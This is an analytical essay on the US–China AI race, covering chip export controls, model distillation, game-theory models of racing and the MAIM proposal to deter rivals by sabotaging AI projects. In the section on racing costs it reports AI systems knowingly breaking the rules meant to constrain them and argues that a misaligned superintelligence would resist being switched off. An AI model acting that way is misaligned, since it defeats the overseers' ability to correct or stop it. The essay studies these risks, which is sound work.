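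Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, China is only a few months behind and uses AI for repression at home and cyberattacks abroad. Anthropic thinks a close race would also lead companies to skip safety checks and make governments hesitate to regulate. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it would profit from the policies it recommends, but the worry about safety is reasonable.

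The argument requires a lead that lasts and a leader who uses it to improve safety, and both are doubtful. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Those figures are now old, and in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. Abiri also shows how politicians use the race as a reason to avoid safety rules. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the US would otherwise lose to China, though Congress did not enact the ban. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

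### The same lead seen from Beijing

Anthropic asks its readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first. The Chinese Communist Party could then have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Chinese officials had the same fear about the United States, where Anthropic had already built Mythos.

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression and to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. A lead big enough to provide that leverage is hard to present as purely protective. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Amodei was referring to the year when democracies had the upper hand, but for Chinese leaders 1991 was the year when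 the Soviet Communist Party lost power and its country broke up. Xi Jinping has repeatedly held up that collapse to his own party as a warning.

Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to retaliate. Fearon doubts that it could, and his reasons may well be right, but a Chinese planner who believes the American advocates has to treat their project as a threat to China's deterrent.

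### Chips, minerals and copied models

The United States has protected its lead mainly by limiting China's supply of advanced chips. When the Commerce Department introduced broad controls in October 2022, it said they would keep China from using such chips in advanced weapons and human rights abuses. Weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider aim, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

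In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". American officials cannot easily disprove this, because the restricted chips have civilian as well as military uses and Sullivan's aim has no upper limit. Export controls also differ from most steps that create a security dilemma. Unlike a battleship, which harms a rival only if someone uses it, they harm Chinese companies as soon as they stop them from buying chips.

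The loss is large. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of chips is one of their main constraints. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the controls work, but the shortage also shows why Beijing would want to escape them.

China has responded to US export controls partly by making more of its own chips. That effort began years before the controls, so they cannot have caused it. But the controls may have strengthened it, since in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, apparently preferring independence to faster progress.

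China's export controls follow American moves more closely. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington extended its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025, soon after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced that foreign firms would need its permission to export many products containing Chinese rare earths. It promised special scrutiny of exports meant for advanced chips or military AI. A month later both governments suspended these latest measures under a trade truce. These moves are the closest in the AI rivalry to the action and reaction in Richardson's equations, and the suspensions show that the process can also reverse.

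Chinese labs have found ways round the American controls too. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law does not prevent this because it covers the sale of chips, not their remote use.

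A 2026 dispute concerned distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts and calls it industrial espionage. The White House published a memo on the practice, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic also wants Congress to clarify that such copying is illegal, which suggests the law is unsettled, although opening fake accounts is dishonest either way. For a lab that can't buy the best chips or access to Claude, copying is a cheap way to avoid falling behind. Each success gives Washington a reason to tighten its controls, which makes copying more attractive.

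The United States has not always acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing. The United States may lose, since at most one country can win. The race could also lead to war, because it would add to uncertainty about the balance of power and to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Finally, people may lose control of the AI itself, in which case neither country wins.

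Developers cannot yet reliably make an AI system pursue the goals they intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues cite systems that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve those goals once switched off.

A race leaves less time to solve this problem. If racing doubles the speed of development, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supposes, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most from the most advanced models and may soon use them to do safety research. That is a fair point, but the research helps only if someone can stop development when it uncovers a problem,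 and stopping is hardest in a close race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who justifies racing to superintelligence by the decisive advantage of building it first must also accept that the race carries a higher risk of disaster. Rivals can copy slow progress or interfere with it, so the first to build superintelligence would probably gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast. But the faster the AI improves, the less time developers have to check that they can still control it. A system that gave such an advantage would also be powerful enough to defeat the world's strongest armies, including that of the country that built it. The argument does not show that disaster is likely, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. They add that even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country,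 and that the public would have little chance to prevent this if the project were secret and hurried.

### How loss of control changes the best choice

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a game in which two countries each choose a cautious or a fast programme. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either goes fast, both suffer harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

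Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4. A country that goes fast alone then has a three-quarters chance of getting 10 and a one-quarter chance of getting 2, minus c in either case. On average, it gets 8 − c.

| Outcome for a country | No shared danger (c = 0) | Small danger (c = 1) | Larger danger (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It goes fast and the rival is cautious | 8 | 7 | 5 |
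| Both go fast | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| The rival goes fast and it is cautious | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With no danger, each country should go fast, and neither is worse off for racing. With a small danger, each should still go fast, but both end up with 5 instead of 6, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. When c rises to 3, going fast against a cautious rival brings only 5, so a country that trusts its rival to be cautious should be cautious too, and the race becomes a stag hunt. This value of c could represent, for example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 30.

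In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c is greater than 2, a country should be cautious when it thinks its rival will be cautious with a probability of at least 2/c. That threshold is two-thirds when c = 3, as in the earlier stag hunt, and one-fifth when c = 10.

If a country is sure its rival will go fast, however, the danger shouldn't affect its choice. It loses c either way, so it should go fast as well. This assumes that two reckless programmes are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that the second fast programme doubles the loss from 3 to 6. If both go fast, each now gets 0, while a country that stays cautious against a fast rival still gets 1. Caution is then the best choice whatever the rival does. In reality, the second programme probably adds some danger without doubling it, and the best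 response to a fast rival depends heavily on how much it adds.

Fear and ambition also look the same in the model, because only the difference between A and B matters. That difference may be large because winning is very good or because losing is terrible. The race is a security dilemma in the strict sense only if both governments want the lead mainly because they fear what would happen if they lost.

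Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Caution is then easier to sustain if it yields more than going fast in the rounds before AGI arrives, and if AGI is still far off. In the example with c = 1, a country that goes fast alone gains 1 if AGI arrives. If the chance of that is 10 per cent per round, caution has to yield only 0.11 more in each round before then, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it has to yield 1 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and caution may not yield more while customers reward whoever has the best model.

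Other models differ mainly in the assumed payoff from racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, with the same numbers as in the earlier example. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate, especially if the rival could steal its model. Katzke and Futerman go much further and make racing alone worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. The last column shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too.

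| Model | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| The same, after both changes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | One-ninth |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But after their two changes, a country still does at least as well by racing, and does better if there is any chance that its rival will race. To support their conclusion, they would also need to value racing alone at less than 3, which they should, because a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. At 2.5, holding back would make sense for a country that thought its rival at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that their numbers show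 only the order of the outcomes, and they rest part of their case on the claim that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Katzke and Futerman's threshold is low because they value racing alone at 2. If they valued it at 9, a country would need to think its rival at least 50 per cent likely to hold back before doing so itself.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead a country to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which losing is worth nothing and the technology is fairly certain to work. The leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both countries make the same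 choice.

| Country | Pauses if its rival does, once C reaches | Pauses even if its rival races, once C reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Two equal rivals are in a stag hunt if C lies between 1.6 and 8.9. The figures for unequal rivals support part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because a leader has reason to be cautious at a lower C. But the laggard becomes harder to restrain. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 88 per cent and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. This result counts against Anthropic's view that a large American lead offers the best prospects for working with China on safety.

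In this model, a country that "pauses" still has an 18 per cent chance of winning against an equal rival that races, so pausing means proceeding very carefully rather than stopping. A complete halt would put it at a greater disadvantage. Two of the model's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The seven argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration changed American policy.

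### If only one side holds back

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that he pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. This is the most serious objection to restraint, and several of the models support it. In RAND's model, a country should go fast if it is sure that its rival will, however great the danger.

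Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example in which racing is still rational. American leaders are about to build superintelligence and believe there is a 10 per cent chance they will lose control of it. If they stop, they believe there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own country's survival will therefore build it, accepting a 10 per cent risk to everyone alive.

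The answer changes if stopping also makes China less likely to build superintelligence. If the chance that China builds it falls below 10 per cent, American leaders should stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They argue that racing gives a rival a reason to race too, and that a country that holds back can still use agreements or threats to restrain its rival. Pethokoukis's objection is therefore much stronger against stopping alone and hoping the rival does the same than against an agreement that each side can check.

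Scholars disagree about whether China is racing to build superintelligence. But a Chinese official who wanted China to race could use the American argument almost unchanged, and could cite the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project as evidence that the United States had already decided to race.

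## Would the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects bring stability?

A government that believes its rival is racing to superintelligence could try to sabotage the rival's projects instead of trying to get there first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that major powers would do this, and that the threat of it could keep the peace. The paper, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would have little reason to seek dominance through AI if they expected rivals to sabotage every attempt.

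The argument starts from the fear that drives the security dilemma. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months might then grow into a decisive strategic advantage. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its rivals.

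The proposed response is an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the target a chance to back down before the next.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off between states with second-strike capabilities, but the two arrangements work quite differently.

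| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| When a state carries out its threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and perhaps more if the conflict escalates |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both populations | Both sides' data centres and chip supplies |
| What each side has to detect | Missile launches | Progress inside a computer system |

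Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the nuclear comparison, and prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage pre-emption, but it is closer to a preventive attack, because the rival need not be about to strike anyone. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

### Why protecting a data centre could provoke an attack

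MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway, while refusing inspections and ignoring earlier warnings, they think other states will have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions".

Hardening a data centre reveals little about motives, as Kydd's model implies. A company has good reasons to protect its data centre from thieves and from state hackers such as Volt Typhoon, and a government that has just heard a threat to sabotage its AI has another reason to harden. Refusing inspections is stronger evidence, but a frightened government might also refuse them, since inspectors would learn where an attack would do most damage.

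Even a government that draws no conclusion about its rival's motives may want to attack before the rival's protection is ready. Suppose the government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival's AI project is a bid for dominance. A successful bid would do the government 100 units of harm, and carrying out sabotage would do it 30, mostly through the risk of retaliation. Sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of ending the project.

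If the government attacks at once, its expected loss is 30 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 38. If it waits, and attacks only if a bid begins, its expected loss is 0.4 × (30 + 0.2 × 100) = 20, because it will probably never have to attack. But if the rival is about to harden the data centre, so that sabotage will work only 20 per cent of the time, a later attack will no longer be worthwhile. Waiting then means accepting a 40 per cent chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 40.

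| Situation | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre stays vulnerable | 38 | 20 |
| It stays vulnerable, but suspicion rises to 60 per cent | 42 | 30 |
| The rival will soon harden it | 38 | 40 |
| The rival will soon harden it, and suspicion rises to 60 per cent | 42 | 60 |

With these invented numbers, even a very suspicious government does better to wait while its rival's data centre stays vulnerable, which is what MAIM gets right. The danger is that once the rival starts to harden the data centre, the government does better to attack immediately, even if it is no more suspicious than before.

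The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to harden its data centres. Because serious cyberattacks usually need access in advance, as Buchanan argued, two states that took MAIM seriously would try to break into each other's data centres in peacetime. An operator who found such an intruder would tighten security, and the state that had lost its access would have to consider whether it was still safe to delay sabotage.

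Some of MAIM's critics recommend the protection that it discourages. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster during the development of AGI, whoever gets there first. A Chinese analyst looking at a fortified American data centre would have trouble telling that strategy from a bid for dominance.

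### Would either side know when to act?

The table assumes that a government can recognise a bid for dominance when one begins. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence through many small steps, like slices of a salami, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

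Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough line. They add that deterrence does not require exact lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Ambiguity can work when the forbidden act is rare and dramatic, like shutting down a power grid, but AI companies are automating their research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. A government drawing the line at full automation would have to decide how little human involvement counts as full automation, and its rival would have a strong incentive to keep a few people nominally in charge.

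Moving the line earlier brings other difficulties, which David Abecassis describes in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. A company that trains a better general programming model will usually also have trained a better AI researcher, whether or not it meant to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve a model considerably after training. A foreign intelligence agency has to judge all this from outside the company.

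Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, so that states would not have to rely on spying alone. Abecassis finds this circular. The threat is supposed to win access to the rival's projects, but without access a state cannot tell when to carry it out. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail on a scale he thinks is unprecedented.

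The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and act. Abecassis thinks it could move too fast for that. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centres. Foreign observers could watch for these more easily, but the line would have a serious drawback, because it would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

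Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that poor intelligence makes a mistaken attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But they also expect, and want, international norms to become more accepting of sabotage. Most governments now regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. That attitude protects peaceful projects as well as dangerous ones, and if it changed, a government acting on bad information would face less restraint.

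### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Damaging a project is easier than stopping it. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is spread across different sites and operators, who could switch it off once they saw an attack spreading. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis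 describes, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both programmes slowed down, but neither stopped. He admits that the sample is small, and players may behave differently from governments.

A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues observe that a country which halts its programme out of fear loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. A short calculation makes their point more exact. Let halting be worth 0, and let success be worth G. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and k whatever the country loses from sabotage beyond what it would have lost by halting. Racing then has an expected value of:

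(1 − s)G − sk

The threat deters only if s, the probability that sabotage succeeds, is at least G / (G + k). When k = 0, as in the objection, sabotage must be certain to succeed. If G = 10 and k = 1, it must succeed at least 91 per cent of the time, and if k rises to 10, it must succeed at least half the time.

A state can raise k by making threats unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats. This would change it from deterrence by denial, where the attacker expects to fail, to deterrence by punishment, where the attacker expects to suffer. Threats of punishment are more likely to escalate.

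Hendrycks and Khoja propose a better way to raise k, which is to threaten sabotage only against the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and leave other AI development alone. A country would keep its profitable AI industry if it avoided those methods, but could lose it to sabotage if it used them. This answers much of the objection if rivals can agree on which methods are off limits and detect their use. Abecassis adds that leaders who dislike risk may hold back even when the odds narrowly favour racing.

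MAIM's proponents also say that it would help even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. But this protection would make later sabotage less likely to work. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined government to bury its data centres, hide them, or spread training across many sites. One commenter on their essay, defending MAIM, suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable. Two status quo states might accept that, but a state bent on dominance would be the first to cheat. Hendrycks and Khoja say the vulnerability need only last some years, until governments can replace it with a verification system.

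If sabotage only delays projects, governments also have less reason to start a conflict by attempting it. In the earlier example, suppose that successful sabotage spares the attacker only half the harm from a rival's bid instead of all of it. The expected loss from attacking early rises from 38 to 54, while the expected loss from waiting is still 40, even if the rival is about to harden its data centre. The government should then leave the project alone. MAIM would deter less than its proponents hope, but governments would also feel much less pressure to attack before the defences go up.

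### How would the victim respond?

The escalation ladder can keep a conflict small only if the victim of sabotage chooses a limited response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than sabotage a data centre without knowing whether the policy covered it. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as proof that vague threats deter. If they are right, the policy's vagueness would also help to protect American AI projects from the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

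Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not require a victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. That may be true of the general risk, but they want states to use the early steps of the ladder to communicate growing discomfort. A covert attack can't do this if the victim blames someone else or thinks its training run failed by accident. If the victim can trace the attack, it would get the message but would also know whom to retaliate against.

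Wildeford and Delaney describe a very different course, in which the United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its projects and make their progress hard for rivals to see. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines, and it would preserve the chance of an outright American victory. Beijing would also see nearly every sign that Hendrycks and Khoja would read as a bid for dominance.

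### When would a state attack first?

Burdette and Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether AGI could lead states into war. It considers four variables, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to arrive fast and give the first country to build it a lasting lead.

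A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analysed three scenarios and found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. It found that a country was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This complicates the case for MAIM, in which the country that is behind uses sabotage to stop the leader from dominating. The leader could use the same methods to keep everyone else behind, and might have better tools. It could justify this as self-defence, since a rival's AGI would threaten its security too.

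Rendall and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that a country would attack to prevent a monopoly: many policymakers still think of superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they don't rule out an attack. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves worry that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leaders' models. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would do little to reassure these countries.

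Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a risk in advising governments about how powerful AI could become. Leaders who understand this may be better prepared, but according to RAND's analysis they may also be more willing to attack. MAIM carries the same risk, because a threat to sabotage AI projects is credible only from a government that takes superintelligence very seriously.

Whether a government would sabotage a rival's AI projects may depend largely on which danger it takes seriously. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extended a game model of the race to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and found that they could create conditions for cooperation. A leader who mainly fears a rival's victory has a reason to sabotage the rival's projects while that still works, but one who mainly fears losing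 control of AI has less to gain from slowing the rival if their own programme continues.

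## Are the rivals driven by fear or by ambition?

More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the United States to slow AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that opponents of a slowdown, some of them in the Trump administration, reply, "What about China?" They believe the United States is roughly six months ahead and fear losing that lead.

If Chinese leaders compete mainly because they fear American power, a six-month American pause would remove part of their reason to hurry, and they might slow down too. If they want to dominate AI themselves, they would use the pause to catch up, and Washington would have given up its lead for nothing. Chinese officials considering restraint have to make the same judgement about Washington's motives.

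### Four objections to the spiral model

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, thinks governments cannot safely judge whether a rival is driven by fear or ambition. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that no state can be certain what another intends now, let alone in ten years. A great power therefore protects itself best by becoming much stronger than its rivals, at their expense if necessary. On this view, China's motive hardly matters, because China would try to dominate Asia even if it were driven by fear.

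Glaser had already answered this kind of argument in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). A state that seeks more power frightens others into arming, so even a selfish state may be safer if it cooperates. A state also doesn't need to be certain that its rival will hold back. In the original stag hunt, it can hold back once it thinks its rival is two-thirds likely to do the same. Mearsheimer is right that some doubt always remains, but that doubt is a reason for caution and doesn't by itself justify a bid for dominance.

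Randall Schweller also criticised the spiral model in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), arguing that if all states wanted only security, none would have anything to fear. Some states do go to war for gain, and neighbours who arm against them have correctly judged the threat. But two peaceful states can still frighten each other if neither can rule out that the other is greedy. Schweller's argument therefore limits how many conflicts the spiral model can explain, but doesn't show that it explains none. Kydd, whose own model produces spirals, similarly concluded that they are rare.

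Sebastian Rosato doubts that technology favouring defence would do much to reduce mistrust. His *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) examines relationships that scholars often describe as trusting, including that between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War, and concludes that the governments remained far from confident about each other's intentions. When defence is cheap, an expansionist state may also buy it while waiting for a better opportunity, so its purchases reveal little about its intentions.

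Defenders of the model can accept all of this. Strong defences make it less disastrous to be wrong about a rival, so a government can hold back while it is still suspicious. In the earlier example, they lowered the trust that restraint requires from two-thirds to one half.

Alexander Wendt disagrees with all of these writers about where the fear comes from. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argues that states learn to be enemies from the way they treat each other, and could learn to be something else. He later pointed out that Americans worry less about 500 British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones. Realists rightly reply that friendship may not survive a change of leader, but the number of weapons does not easily explain why Americans worry more about North Korea's.

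His argument has a close parallel in the debate about AI. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) suggest in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that talk of a race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. If so, American officials who believe in a race would help to start one.

### What 1914 and 1939 can teach

Defenders of the spiral model often cite 1914. German leaders feared that Russia would complete a huge rearmament programme by about 1917 and become too strong to defeat. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged the foreign minister to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. Yet the historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany had wanted to dominate Europe, and pointed to a list of sweeping war aims from September 1914. Officials wrote the list after the fighting began, so it is weak evidence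 of why Germany went to war, but historians still disagree about how much of German policy came from fear.

The case of 1939 is much clearer. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the mainly German-speaking border regions of Czechoslovakia, which he had called his last territorial demand in Europe. A government driven by fear might have relaxed after that concession, but six months later his army occupied Prague. This showed Hitler's ambition in a way that his weapons alone could not. Within weeks Britain promised to defend Poland, but Czechoslovakia had already lost its independence.

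A rival's response to restraint is therefore better evidence of its motives than the size of its arsenal. The table applies this test and others to AI, and also covers companies, which may compete for their own reasons.

| What to look for | A fearful government | An ambitious government | Companies seeking profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a rival's restraint | Slows down too, perhaps after a delay | Uses the time to get ahead | Carry on as long as customers pay |
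| Aim of its AI plans | Not to depend on the rival or fall far behind | A lasting lead over everyone | More sales and fewer rules |
| Military programmes | Protect its forces and its ability to retaliate | Prepare to take territory or coerce others | Sell to whoever is buying |
| Proposals for agreements | Limits and checks that also bind itself | Limits that bind mainly the rival | Rules that hurt competitors |

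### What Washington and Beijing have done

American plans use the language of ambition. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House described a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. Arbel and Tokson report that he accepted the risk of imperfectly aligned AI because he thought moving too slowly was more dangerous.

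Other American statements express fear. Vice President JD Vance said that if the United States paused for safety's sake, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. A politician can sincerely express both fear and ambition, and a government that believes only dominance will keep it safe is behaving as Mearsheimer expects. The difference between the two motives matters little to Beijing, which can read the word "dominance" in an official plan but cannot check whether fear motivated it.

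Chinese plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also don't see the secrecy that surrounded the race for nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

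"Almost entirely" allows for an exception such as Alibaba, which plans to reach superintelligence. But the $53 billion it means to invest is only about a tenth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 for Stargate, their American data-centre project. The comparison is rough, since actual spending on Stargate has fallen well behind the announced plan. It is also weak evidence about motives, because Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want, so their spending could be lower even if their government wanted to race.

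China's military programmes look more ambitious than its AI plans. Its official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, the fourth consecutive yearly rise of more than 7 per cent. But the Trump administration was seeking about $1 trillion for American defence, several times the official Chinese figure, so a fearful China would also have had reason to spend more. China's preparations to take Taiwan are harder to explain by fear. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China expected to be able to win a war over the island by the end of 2027. That is a rival's judgement of what China could do, and does not show that Xi Jinping has decided to do it. Beijing would deny that it is expansionist, because it considers Taiwan part of China already. But Taiwan's government and most of its people want to keep things as they are, and by that standard China is not a status quo state.

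Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see the same ambition in Chinese diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and called for countries to share technology and develop rules together. Dodge and Hochberg argue that such proposals would serve Chinese power because China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They add that China could sign an agreement and secretly break it, as Germany did with the Treaty of Versailles, while American courts made American companies comply.

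Their first reason is sound but limited, because a frightened country that was behind would also want the leader to slow down. Their second assumes that China resembles interwar Germany, which is the point in dispute. The best way to find out would be to ask Beijing to accept inspections that would expose cheating. Dodge and Hochberg think inspections could never expose it, because the same model has both civilian and military uses. If they are right, even a sincere Chinese government could not prove its sincerity, and its proposals are poor evidence of whether it is sincere.

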